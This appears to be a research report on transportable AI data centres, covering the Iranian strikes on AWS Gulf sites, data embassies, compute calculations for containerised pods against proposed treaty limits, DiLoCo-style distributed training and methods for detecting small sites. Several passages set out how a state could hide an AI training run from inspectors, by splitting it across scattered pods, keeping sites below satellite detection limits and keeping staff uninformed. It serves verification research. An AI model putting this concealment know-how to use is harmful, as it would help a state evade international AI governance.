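On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another came down near a site in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

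To guard against failures, AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, groups of one or more data centres with separate power and cooling. The zones in a region are at most 100 kilometres apart, and if one fails, the others take over its work. This protects customers against a fire or a power cut, which would rarely affect two zones at once, but not against an attacker who hits several. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, and banks, payment firms and the delivery app Careem reported disruption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

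In the first days, AP described the disruption as localised. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that neither Amazon nor any American or Bahraini official had confirmed it. In September AWS admitted that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

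Most customers in Bahrain avoided the permanent losses because they had followed AWS's advice to move their work to other regions before the second zone failed, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. They moved software and data over a network and left the hardware behind. The owner of a transportable unit might also have moved it out in the weeks between the two failures, but would have needed a safe route out of an island state under attack and a second site with power and cooling.

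The damaged sites were general cloud data centres, and the reports don't mention any loss of AI training. But Iran has also threatened the region's largest AI project, Stargate UAE. This one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the cluster's location, which was not public at the time. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

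Governments had reason to disperse their data centres after this, but evidence that they did so came slowly. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) described data centres as expensive to hide and easy to disable, because an attacker need only destroy the cooling, transformers or generators. It discussed reinforced buildings and air defences but named no government that had decided to disperse. In September Reuters reported that the Emirates were revising the five-gigawatt project. Four unnamed sources said it would now probably become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single campus of 26 square kilometres, and that the first phase would continue with extra protection. The revised plan wasn't final, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

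If the report is right, the attacks did change a major decision, but not in favour of transportable units. The Emirates are considering underground halls and sites inside mountains, which are even harder to move than ordinary buildings. The sites would also remain large. Even if the Emirates divided the remaining four gigawatts among 40 sites, each would average 100 megawatts, more than ten times Fossefall's order.

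### Data embassies

A state that fears an attack at home can also keep computers in a friendly country, but the host's courts and police could normally search or seize them. A data embassy solves this problem through an agreement in which the host lets the other state control the computers and gives up some of its own legal powers over them.

The best-known example is the data embassy that Estonia set up in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty. Estonia keeps copies of essential state records there so that its government could keep working if an enemy destroyed its data centres or occupied the country. Under the treaty, Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's space in the data centre without permission, and the space is immune from search and seizure. The two states needed a separate treaty because the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects diplomatic missions, and a rented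 server room is not obviously part of one.

Gulf states have offered similar protection to attract foreign customers. A 2018 Bahraini law lets data from approved foreign countries stay under those countries' laws while stored in a Bahraini data centre. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, goes further. It would let a foreign government run a data centre on Saudi soil under its own law if the two states signed an agreement. It would also let private customers of a Saudi provider keep their data under a foreign country's law.

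None of these arrangements has rules for hardware that moves. The Estonian treaty protects particular premises, so a container in Luxembourg could qualify only if the two governments agreed to treat its plot as protected premises. It would lose that protection once it crossed the French border. States could write a treaty that protects the container itself. The Vienna Convention is a partial precedent, since it gives an embassy's vehicles immunity from search within the host country.

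Such a treaty would prevent a host state from keeping any promise to open all the AI data centres on its territory to inspectors, because its own officials would have no right to enter a unit controlled by another state. The inspectors would need that state's consent.

Legal immunity does not protect a data centre from physical attack. Bahrain could promise foreign customers that its courts would not interfere with their data, but it could not stop Iranian drones. Brookings argues that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the physical safety of American data centres abroad.

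### What buyers gain, and what they pay

Most buyers of small, quickly installed units have ordinary reasons to want them. Speed is probably the most common, because a module that fits within the grid's spare capacity avoids much of the wait for a connection. Large data centres also face growing opposition, and some American states are moving towards a ban on new ones, according to Brookings. A modular site lets the buyer spend gradually. Fossefall, for example, can add transformers and cables with each batch of modules, so it doesn't have to pay for a gigawatt's worth before it has customers.

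Another reason to want computing that can be moved is to use cheap stranded energy, or to work in mines and on ships and oil rigs, where the network is slow or unreliable. Disaster response is another plausible use, although the best evidence for it is indirect. The Michigan demonstration was for the Army, but a rescue service could use the same equipment to search drone video for survivors after an earthquake had cut the phone lines.

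Transportable data centres cost more per unit of computing than large ones, as their sellers acknowledge. When Armada signed a letter of intent with Nscale, a European builder of large AI data centres, the two companies said Nscale's large sites offered "superior unit economics" (Armada, 2026). They proposed to use those sites for most of the capacity and Armada's modules for places the large sites couldn't serve.

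A small owner may also leave its chips idle for much of the time. A cloud company can rent a chip to someone else when one customer finishes with it. An army that keeps a container for emergencies can't easily do so, and an air gap makes it harder still. Suppose that the container is in use 30 per cent of the time and the chips in a large data centre 80 per cent. Each hour of use then costs the army more than two and a half times as much, even if both paid the same price for their chips.

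The extra money buys real independence from cloud companies and vulnerable networks, but much less from the few firms that make the chips or the governments that control their exports. A state that mainly fears losing its supply of chips would probably get more protection from stockpiling spare chips than from buying a containerised data centre.

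## What small sites can compute, alone and joined together

A transportable container with 576 current chips could reach one proposed treaty's limit on training compute in about three weeks. It would need about sixty years to reach the limits in two other proposals, so training models at that scale in containers would require joining a great many of them together.

### One pod on its own

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

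training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

The result is in FLOP if the speed is in FLOP/s and the time is in seconds. The peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip that never waits. In practice, chips wait for data and for each other, so they achieve only a fraction of their peak speed. This fraction is the utilisation, and 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption for a well-run site.

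The chips for Duos Edge AI's 576-chip pods are Nvidia B300s, according to the lender's release *$98.1M in asset-backed debt financing* (2026). Nvidia lists a server with eight B300s at 36 × 10^15 FLOP/s for sixteen-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparse calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Training normally uses dense calculations, which run at half that rate, or 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. A pod therefore achieves:

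576 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP per second

The table applies the same assumptions to a single server and to Armada's Orion, although Orion's buyers can choose other chips.

| Size of training run | One server (8 chips) | One pod (576 chips) | One Orion (2,880 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 16 days | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| 10^23 FLOP | 5 months | 2 days | 11 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4 years | 22 days | 4 days |
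| 10^25 FLOP | 44 years | 7 months | 6 weeks |
| 10^26 FLOP | 440 years | 6 years | 15 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4,400 years | 61 years | 12 years |

The times in the table are based on training with sixteen-bit numbers, which is a cautious choice. A B300 is twice as fast on eight-bit numbers, so a developer who trained with those and kept utilisation at 40 per cent would need half the time shown. Measured by eight-bit speed, a pod equals about 1,300 H100s.

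Nvidia's DSX POD holds 504 of its next-generation Rubin chips in a container that weighs about 28 tonnes, according to Infobae's *Nvidia reduce de seis meses a 14 días el tiempo de instalación* (2026). Nvidia's preliminary figures for each Rubin chip are 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with sixteen-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10^15 with eight-bit ones. At 40 per cent utilisation, a DSX POD would reach 10^24 FLOP in 14 days with sixteen-bit numbers and in just over three days with eight-bit ones. The three-day figure may be too optimistic, because it is hard to keep such fast chips supplied with data. The container would fit on one lorry and have the rated output of about 4,500 H100s, close to that of the 5,000-chip cluster that Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide. TechRadar reports that deliveries should begin in early 2027.

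If the computing needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, a project that starts a year later needs only a third as much. Runs much longer than a year are therefore rarely worth starting, and nobody would run a pod for 61 years. In one year, a B300 pod performs about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act but far below the total for the largest training runs.

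### The limits in proposed agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development by international agreement. Four of them concentrate on methods of verification and leave the compute threshold open. The other four, all from 2025, give figures:

- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues
- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues
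- *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues
- *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Hardware banned above | Hardware licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No figure | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
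| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The limits that governments might set on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the importance of a single pod depends on which they choose. If the limit were 10^27, they could ignore the chance of one pod exceeding it. If it were 10^24, every pod could exceed it within a month, and the owner could then move the pod or give it other work.

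The hardware limits are easier for a pod to exceed. A B300 pod is rated at 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s with sixteen-bit numbers, above the level at which Miotti and colleagues or Aguirre would require a licence. Eight pods would pass the 10^19 ban and 78 would pass the 10^20 ban. Half as many would be enough if the authority measured speed with eight-bit numbers, so an agreement has to specify which kind it means. It also has to specify whether pods at different addresses count together, because otherwise an owner could stay below the limit by spreading them out.

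Scher and colleagues would monitor hardware above 16 H100s, the lowest hardware limit. A single server with eight B300s has the output of about 18 H100s, so it exceeds that limit only if the authority counts output rather than chips. A pod contains 72 such servers.

### How many pods would match a leading run

Training xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer would need about 62 B300 pods to do that much in 180 days, if joining them didn't reduce their performance. The pods would contain about 36,000 chips and, at the $25 million per pod that Duos's lender provided, would cost at least $1.5 billion. Leading runs have probably grown since Grok 4, and one ten times as large would take about 620 pods.

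Putting dozens of containers on one site is realistic. LG CNS plans to put about 50 of its AI Boxes in Busan, and if each held 576 B300s, the site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a little over seven months. Doing the same with the containers at 50 different addresses would be harder.

### Why distance slows training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, in many small steps. When several groups of chips train one model in the ordinary way, each group has a full copy of the model and works through a different batch of data. It uses that batch to calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. The groups then average their gradients and make the same changes to every copy. No group can begin the next step until the slowest group's gradient has arrived.

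Two B300 pods joined by a line that carries 10 gigabits per second would take much longer to train a model with 100 billion parameters than one pod working alone. At each step, each pod processes 4 million tokens, the word fragments that models read. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each pod performs about 2.4 × 10^18 operations per step, which takes less than five seconds. The pods must then exchange their gradients, which are 200 gigabytes each at two bytes per parameter. The exchange takes 160 seconds, so the pods would be idle 97 per cent of the time.

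The pods would need a connection of about 350 gigabits per second to send the gradient as quickly as they calculate it. A large company can build that between permanent data centres, but the owner of a container at a mine or landfill site probably can't.

Chips working on the same copy of a model also exchange partial results within each step, and those exchanges are even less suited to long distances. Each site should therefore hold a complete copy. A pod of 72 B300 servers can do this easily, because it has about 150 terabytes of fast memory. Training a model with a trillion parameters takes roughly 16 terabytes for the parameters, the gradients and the other values kept for each parameter, plus some working space.

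### Training with fewer exchanges

Pods can avoid most of this waiting if they exchange results less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its ideas go back to federated learning, in which many phones or computers train a shared model without sending their owners' data to a central server, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains. DiLoCo applies the same approach to a smaller number of powerful sites:

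1. Every site receives the same model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, *H*, which is often in the hundreds.
3. Each site calculates the difference between the model it started with and the model it has now.
4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site receives the updated model and begins another round.

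Suppose that *w* stands for the shared parameters at the start of a round and *w*₁ to *w*ₘ for the parameters at the *m* sites when it ends. The average difference is then:

Δ = ((*w* − *w*₁) + (*w* − *w*₂) + … + (*w* − *w*ₘ)) / *m*

DiLoCo treats Δ like a gradient and applies momentum, so the update also continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that this produced much better models than subtracting Δ from *w* directly, which gives the average of all the copies.

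In the two-pod example, setting *H* to 128 lets each pod work for about ten minutes before it spends 160 seconds exchanging results, which cuts its idle time from 97 to 21 per cent.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, removes most of the remaining wait. It divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, while the chips keep training. A site applies each incoming fragment a few steps late, which does little harm if the delay is short. Staggering the exchanges also lowers the peak demand on the line. The two pods would need a steady 2.7 gigabits per second, which a commercial fibre connection can provide.

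Streaming DiLoCo still requires every site to keep pace with the others, so one broken site can hold up the rest. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes that requirement. A central program, the synchroniser, collects fragments from the sites and returns updated ones. It waits only for a minimum number of sites to report, plus a short extra period if there is time to spare. Sites that miss the deadline continue training and join a later update.

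The synchroniser also gives more weight to sites that have done more work. Each site's weight is based on the number of tokens it has processed since the last update, multiplied by the number it processed per step. A site that completes half as many steps of the same size as another gets half the weight, while one that completes the same number of steps with half the data in each gets a quarter.

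*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further and drops the requirement that the sites hold identical copies of the model. The sites mix their parameters only approximately, so their copies always differ a little. In experiments, this kept the chips busier and made training less vulnerable to network failures, but training became less stable as the copies differed more.

### How well it works

All these methods reduce traffic between sites but make the model somewhat worse. The sites' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and averaging those copies works less well than averaging gradients at every step. Longer rounds of separate training reduce traffic further but let the copies drift more.

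*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured this trade-off with a small language model. The table shows the total data the computers sent and received, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

| Method | Data, 2 computers | Perplexity, 2 computers | Data, 4 computers | Perplexity, 4 computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 200,000 GB | 34.13 | 300,000 GB | 34.12 |
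| DiLoCo, exchange every 128 steps | 94 GB | 35.35 | 141 GB | 33.33 |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 512 steps | 23.6 GB | 36.37 | 35.5 GB | 35.99 |
| The paper's own method, every 128 steps | 6.7 GB | 35.48 | 16.8 GB | 35.48 |

Exchanging every 512 steps made the model 5 to 7 per cent worse by this measure. Exchanging every 128 steps made it slightly worse on two computers and slightly better on four, so differences of that size may be chance. Fewer exchanges explain only a factor of 128 in the large data savings. Ordinary training in this experiment must also have sent far more data at each step than DiLoCo did at each exchange, so the same ratio may not hold elsewhere.

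According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), models trained with DiLoCo on up to eight copies had predicted text as well as conventionally trained ones, even when each exchange between copies took several seconds. Researchers had rarely tested how well the models performed practical tasks, especially after fine-tuning. Google's team later reported that models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo performed about as well as conventionally trained ones on text and images, and that further training worked normally.

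Google's team also simulated failures in very large systems, assuming that each chip breaks down about once a year. They measured the share of the system's time that went into useful training. With 150,000 chips in a single group, the share was 88 per cent, even when the system could continue without the broken parts. With the chips split into 16 independent groups, it was 99 per cent. With 2.4 million chips, it was 40 per cent for a single group and 86 per cent for 16 groups. These figures are estimates, because the team used only thousands of real chips and simulated the rest.

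Training runs over the ordinary internet have been far smaller than the run needed to train a leading model in scattered containers. The largest in Epoch AI's comparison used roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's computing. One B300 pod could do that in 11 days. DiLoCo had matched ordinary training with eight copies of the model, and a run across 63 pods would involve nearly eight times as many. It might still work, but the developer would be taking a considerable risk with a billion-dollar project.

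If the combined run took 30 per cent more computing, the developer would need 81 pods instead of 63. A model that came out worse than expected after six months of training would be a bigger setback than having to add 18 pods.

### Inference

Sites running inference hardly need to work together, because each can answer questions with its own copy of the model. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, so it fits in a single B300 server, which has 2.1 terabytes of memory. A pod could run 72 copies, each serving many users at once.

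Sending the answers also takes little bandwidth. A million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, is 32 megabits per second, roughly one-eightieth of what the two pods needed for Streaming DiLoCo.

Scher and Thiergart want to use this difference to enforce limits on training. They propose, for example, that a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an outside connection that is fast enough for text but too slow for ordinary gradients. Low-communication methods make such a limit harder to set. In the experiment with two computers, the paper's own method sent one-fourteenth as much data as DiLoCo with the same interval between exchanges. If it saved as much in the example of two pods, their traffic would fall to about 190 megabits per second, only six times the traffic from inference. An authority could still set a limit between those two rates, but it would have less room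 for error.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on much less data. It is one form of post-training, and Scher and colleagues propose a separate ban on post-training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. A B300 pod would reach that limit in about two days and a single server in about five months, so an owner could break this rule without joining any sites together.

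An owner with several sites can fine-tune a different version of the model at each, with no traffic between them. If the sites work on one version together, they can reduce the traffic by training a small set of additional parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If the additional parameters came to 1 per cent of the 100 billion in the earlier example, each update would be 2 gigabytes instead of 200.

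### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so a developer can spread this over many small sites and adjust the parameters at one larger site.

The small sites send back text and scores, which take up little bandwidth. They also need updated parameters from time to time, about 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. Sending these once an hour takes less than half a gigabit per second, and a courier could deliver them daily on a pocket-sized drive. But the small sites work with an outdated model between deliveries, and its attempts are less useful for training if it is too old.

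This creates a problem for monitoring, because a container that generates attempts for training a new model may look from outside exactly like one that answers customers' questions. A limit on outside bandwidth wouldn't stop the training work, since both containers produce text. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, but accept that future agreements may have to cover post-training and inference.

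### What many small sites cost, and the traces they leave

Every additional site needs people to maintain it. If each chip broke down once a year, a pod of 576 chips would have a fault every 15 hours, and 63 pods would have about 100 a day. Decoupled DiLoCo can train around a broken site, but the simulation assumes that the missing chips return after a while. Some will return after a restart, but others will need a new part fitted by a technician, who might be hours away from an isolated container.

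Carbon3.ai planned six full-time workers for Derbyshire. If 63 scattered sites each needed that many, the owner would employ nearly 400 people, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and staff interviews could be used to check compliance with relatively little preparation, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The owner could keep most staff from knowing, since a technician can replace a chip without knowing what it computes. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that a small site has fewer employees and a lower public profile, which makes it harder to discover than a campus.

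Mixed hardware causes further losses. A network built up over two or three years will probably contain several generations of chips. With the original DiLoCo, fast sites wait for slow ones at the end of every round, unless the developer gives the slow sites less work. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids the wait, but it gives slow sites less influence on the model, even though an old pod still uses its full supply of electricity.

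The traffic between sites would also leave a trace. At 2.7 gigabits per second, each pod would send about 5 petabytes in 180 days. Encryption would hide the contents, but the telephone company would still see a heavy, steady flow between places that might have no obvious reason to communicate. An ordinary satellite link couldn't carry that much, so every pod would need fibre. With a central synchroniser, much of the traffic would go to or from one place, and an investigator who found it could follow the connections to the other sites.

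A state breaking an agreement might accept these costs and risks, so Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Baker and colleagues want states to check for large, scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres. Their methods cover thousands of chips working for months, which would include the 63 pods as a group but not one pod on its own.

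A state that wanted to hide such a run could cut costs by placing more pods at each site. Eight sites with eight pods each would need only eight crews and eight fibre connections, and the number of copies would stay within the range where DiLoCo has matched ordinary training. But at 1.2 megawatts per pod, each site would have an IT load of nearly 10 megawatts, about the size at which analysts can begin to identify data centres reliably from satellite images.

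## Finding small and short-lived sites from outside

Outside observers look for the electricity, cooling, building work, suppliers and staff that a data centre needs. A campus needs so much of each that its owner can hardly keep it secret. But a container of current AI chips uses only about as much electricity as a large hotel or hospital, and its operator may move it before anyone investigates.

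### What each method observes

Optical satellites photograph sites in daylight, and how much they show depends on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends 50 centimetres or better for recognising the main features of a large data centre. A 40-foot container would be about 24 pixels long and 5 wide in such an image. An analyst could see that it was a container but not what was in it. The same container would cover less than a third of one pixel in the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which have pixels 10 metres wide.

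Satellites are best at following construction. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna is building a 100-megawatt data centre, fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. Observers had well over a year of images to help them notice the site and check the company's claims. They would get much less warning of a containerised data centre, because a crew may need only a couple of weeks to install one on a prepared site.

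Finished sites are harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably identify even very large data centres without a hint of where to look, because the buildings can look generic. In a rainy region, cloud may hide a site for weeks. Images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, imaging the whole of a country the size of the United Kingdom once would cost about $3.7 million, and doing so every ten days would cost more than $130 million a year. A government could pay that, but it would also need people or software to study the images.

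Infrared satellites measure heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes them as especially promising for finding concealed data centres, because heat is hard to mask. Heat also shows whether a site is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt data centre whose rooftop cooling units were installed but uniformly cold. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, concluded that the site had not started operating. Satellite images are less detailed than drone images. HotSat-2, a commercial infrared satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, at which a 40-foot container is between three and four pixels long and less than one wide. A warm patch that small could just as easily come from another source, such as a bakery.

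Aircraft and drones can get closer than satellites and photograph a site from the side. In spring 2025, photographs taken from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, although the available permits covered only 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. But a state that wants to hide a site can refuse aircraft access to its airspace.

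Electricity records can reveal a data centre by its steady demand. Most commercial buildings use far more power by day than by night, while AI hardware runs around the clock. A grid company would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state would have to let outsiders see the records, and that an owner who generates power on site doesn't appear in them.

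An energy reading becomes more useful once inspectors have found a site, because they can use it to work out the most computing the owner could have done. At 40 per cent utilisation, a pod with 576 B300 chips and an IT load of 1.2 megawatts performs about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for every 1,000 megawatt-hours its computers use. An owner whose fuel receipts account for only 100 megawatt-hours can't have used the pod for a 10^24 FLOP training run.

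Permits and company documents often reveal a site before it opens. Data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and Epoch AI uses these to learn how many generators a site will have and how powerful they are. Carbon3.ai needed planning permission for its five pods in Derbyshire, so the public could learn about them before they arrived. An army may not have to publish such documents. Companies can be secretive too. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes American developers who work through obscure holding companies for as long as possible, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC.

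Suppliers, customs offices and banks hold records of purchases. If a region's imports of AI chips suddenly rose far beyond what its declared data centres need, that would suggest an undeclared one. Even a single pod costs roughly $25 million, enough for a bank to flag the purchase. The American government already makes similar checks on exported weapons under its Blue Lantern programme, before it grants a licence and after the goods arrive. Purchase records lead to the buyer, but they don't show where the buyer has put the pod.

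Whistleblowers can report a site that can't be recognised from outside. Governments can encourage them with money and legal protection. The American financial regulator, for instance, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and three people received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch. Scher and Thiergart think authorities could have such human sources working within a year. The information also remains somewhat useful after a unit has moved, because a driver or technician can say where it was and who owned it.

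Other sensors detect vibration, noise or radio emissions, but they must be near the suspected site. They can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a whole country.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, and then studies satellite images and permits. It sometimes finds others by accident, as when its researchers were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio and came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

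Once they have the location, the researchers want to know how much power the site uses, because that indicates how many chips it can hold. Cooling equipment is the best visible clue, as the Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The estimate takes four steps:

1. The researchers buy an image with a resolution of about 30 centimetres and identify the type of cooling.
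2. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter or the unit's floor area.
3. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products.
4. They convert the total into an IT load:

IT load = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system has to remove as well.

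The researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what they calculated from the water flow listed in a permit.

Most estimates are less accurate than that. Judging by product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where the researchers had another figure to compare, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of it. That is encouraging, although they had adjusted the model to fit some of the same data. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another is a bigger danger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible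 for a building of that size. The method also fails on Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

An error of a factor of two matters more for a container than for a campus. A rough estimate is enough to show that Colossus 2 is above every proposed limit. But if an analyst put a pod's IT load at 1.2 megawatts, the true load could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.4 megawatts, or about 650 to 2,600 H100-equivalents with the same type of chip. An agreement with a limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents could not rely on such an estimate. Before estimating the load, the analyst would also have to establish that the container held AI chips and not refrigerated goods such as frozen food, since both need cooling fans.

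### How size changes what is visible

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how easily outsiders could recognise data centres of three sizes. They asked what cooling equipment each would have and how many ordinary American commercial buildings have the same equipment.

| Computing capacity | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
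| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning: 43% of buildings, with 58% of all floor space |

The largest of the three sites would look odd because it would have a row of cooling towers normally found on a much larger building. Its chips need only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and such towers usually serve buildings many times that size. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would have the same long metal boxes as a hospital or supermarket. Three per cent of buildings have these boxes, which is 30,000 in every million. A site with 100 H100-equivalents would use ordinary air conditioning.

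Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. An authority could visit every site above 10 megawatts, but to find the smallest data centres it would also have to consider the millions of shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges that use as much power.

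A test by the researcher Joshua Clymer supports the 10-megawatt boundary. He built a classifier, a program for identifying data centres, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample. It missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites are too few to support a firm conclusion. A classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their boundary rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The result for large sites also needs caution, because recognising a data centre in a test sample is much easier than finding one in a large country. The Federation of American Scientists thinks such a search may not be feasible.

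### Why a modern container is easier to notice

The container in this analysis is out of date. Koopmanschap and Barten based it on a 2018 data sheet for Vertiv's SmartMod, which held about 100 kilowatts of equipment and had two to six indoor cooling units connected to condensers outside. LG CNS's 1.2-megawatt AI Box gives off twelve times as much heat, so it belongs with the sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents in the table.

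The chillers or dry coolers for a container of AI chips might take up as much ground as the container itself. A good satellite image would show them, along with a transformer and perhaps a row of generators, but an analyst might not recognise the group as a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists describes both chillers and backup generators as looking like containers. Its analyst also noticed white container units on an unpaved lot at Colossus and reasonably judged that they were probably there for storage or construction. An analyst would have reason to conclude the same about a container full of AI chips.

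Better chips make detection even harder, because observers notice a site's power use and heat. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site in three years will hold about four times as much computing as one today and look the same from outside.

Sites below 10 megawatts can already exceed the two strictest proposed limits on training. At 40 per cent utilisation, eight B300 pods, which total just under 10 megawatts, would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three days and 10^25 in four weeks. To enforce either limit, an authority would have to find sites smaller than those Clymer's test suggests satellites can reliably detect.

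### How long a unit stays

The longer a unit stays in one place, the more chances observers have to find it. Suppose that they study a new image of the site every *t* days, and that each image gives them a chance *p* of recognising the unit. They miss it on one image with a chance of 1 − *p*. If the unit stays for *T* days, they get *T*/*t* images, and the chance that at least one gives it away is:

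1 − (1 − *p*)^(*T*/*t*)

With *p* = 0.3 and an image every ten days, a unit that stays for 30 days appears on three images. The chance of missing it on all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent, so observers find it 66 per cent of the time. If it stays for 180 days, they find it more than 99 per cent of the time.

After the unit is found, inspectors still have to reach it before it leaves. The third column of the table therefore counts only images taken at least 14 days before the unit leaves, on the assumption that inspectors need two weeks to study the image, get permission and travel. The last column shows the results if the unit is harder to recognise.

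| Dwell time | Found, *p* = 0.3 | Found in time for an inspection, *p* = 0.3 | Found, *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 53% | 22% | 10% |
| 30 days | 66% | 43% | 14% |
| 7 weeks | 83% | 71% | 22% |
| 180 days | Over 99% | Over 99% | 60% |
| 1 year | Over 99% | Over 99% | 85% |

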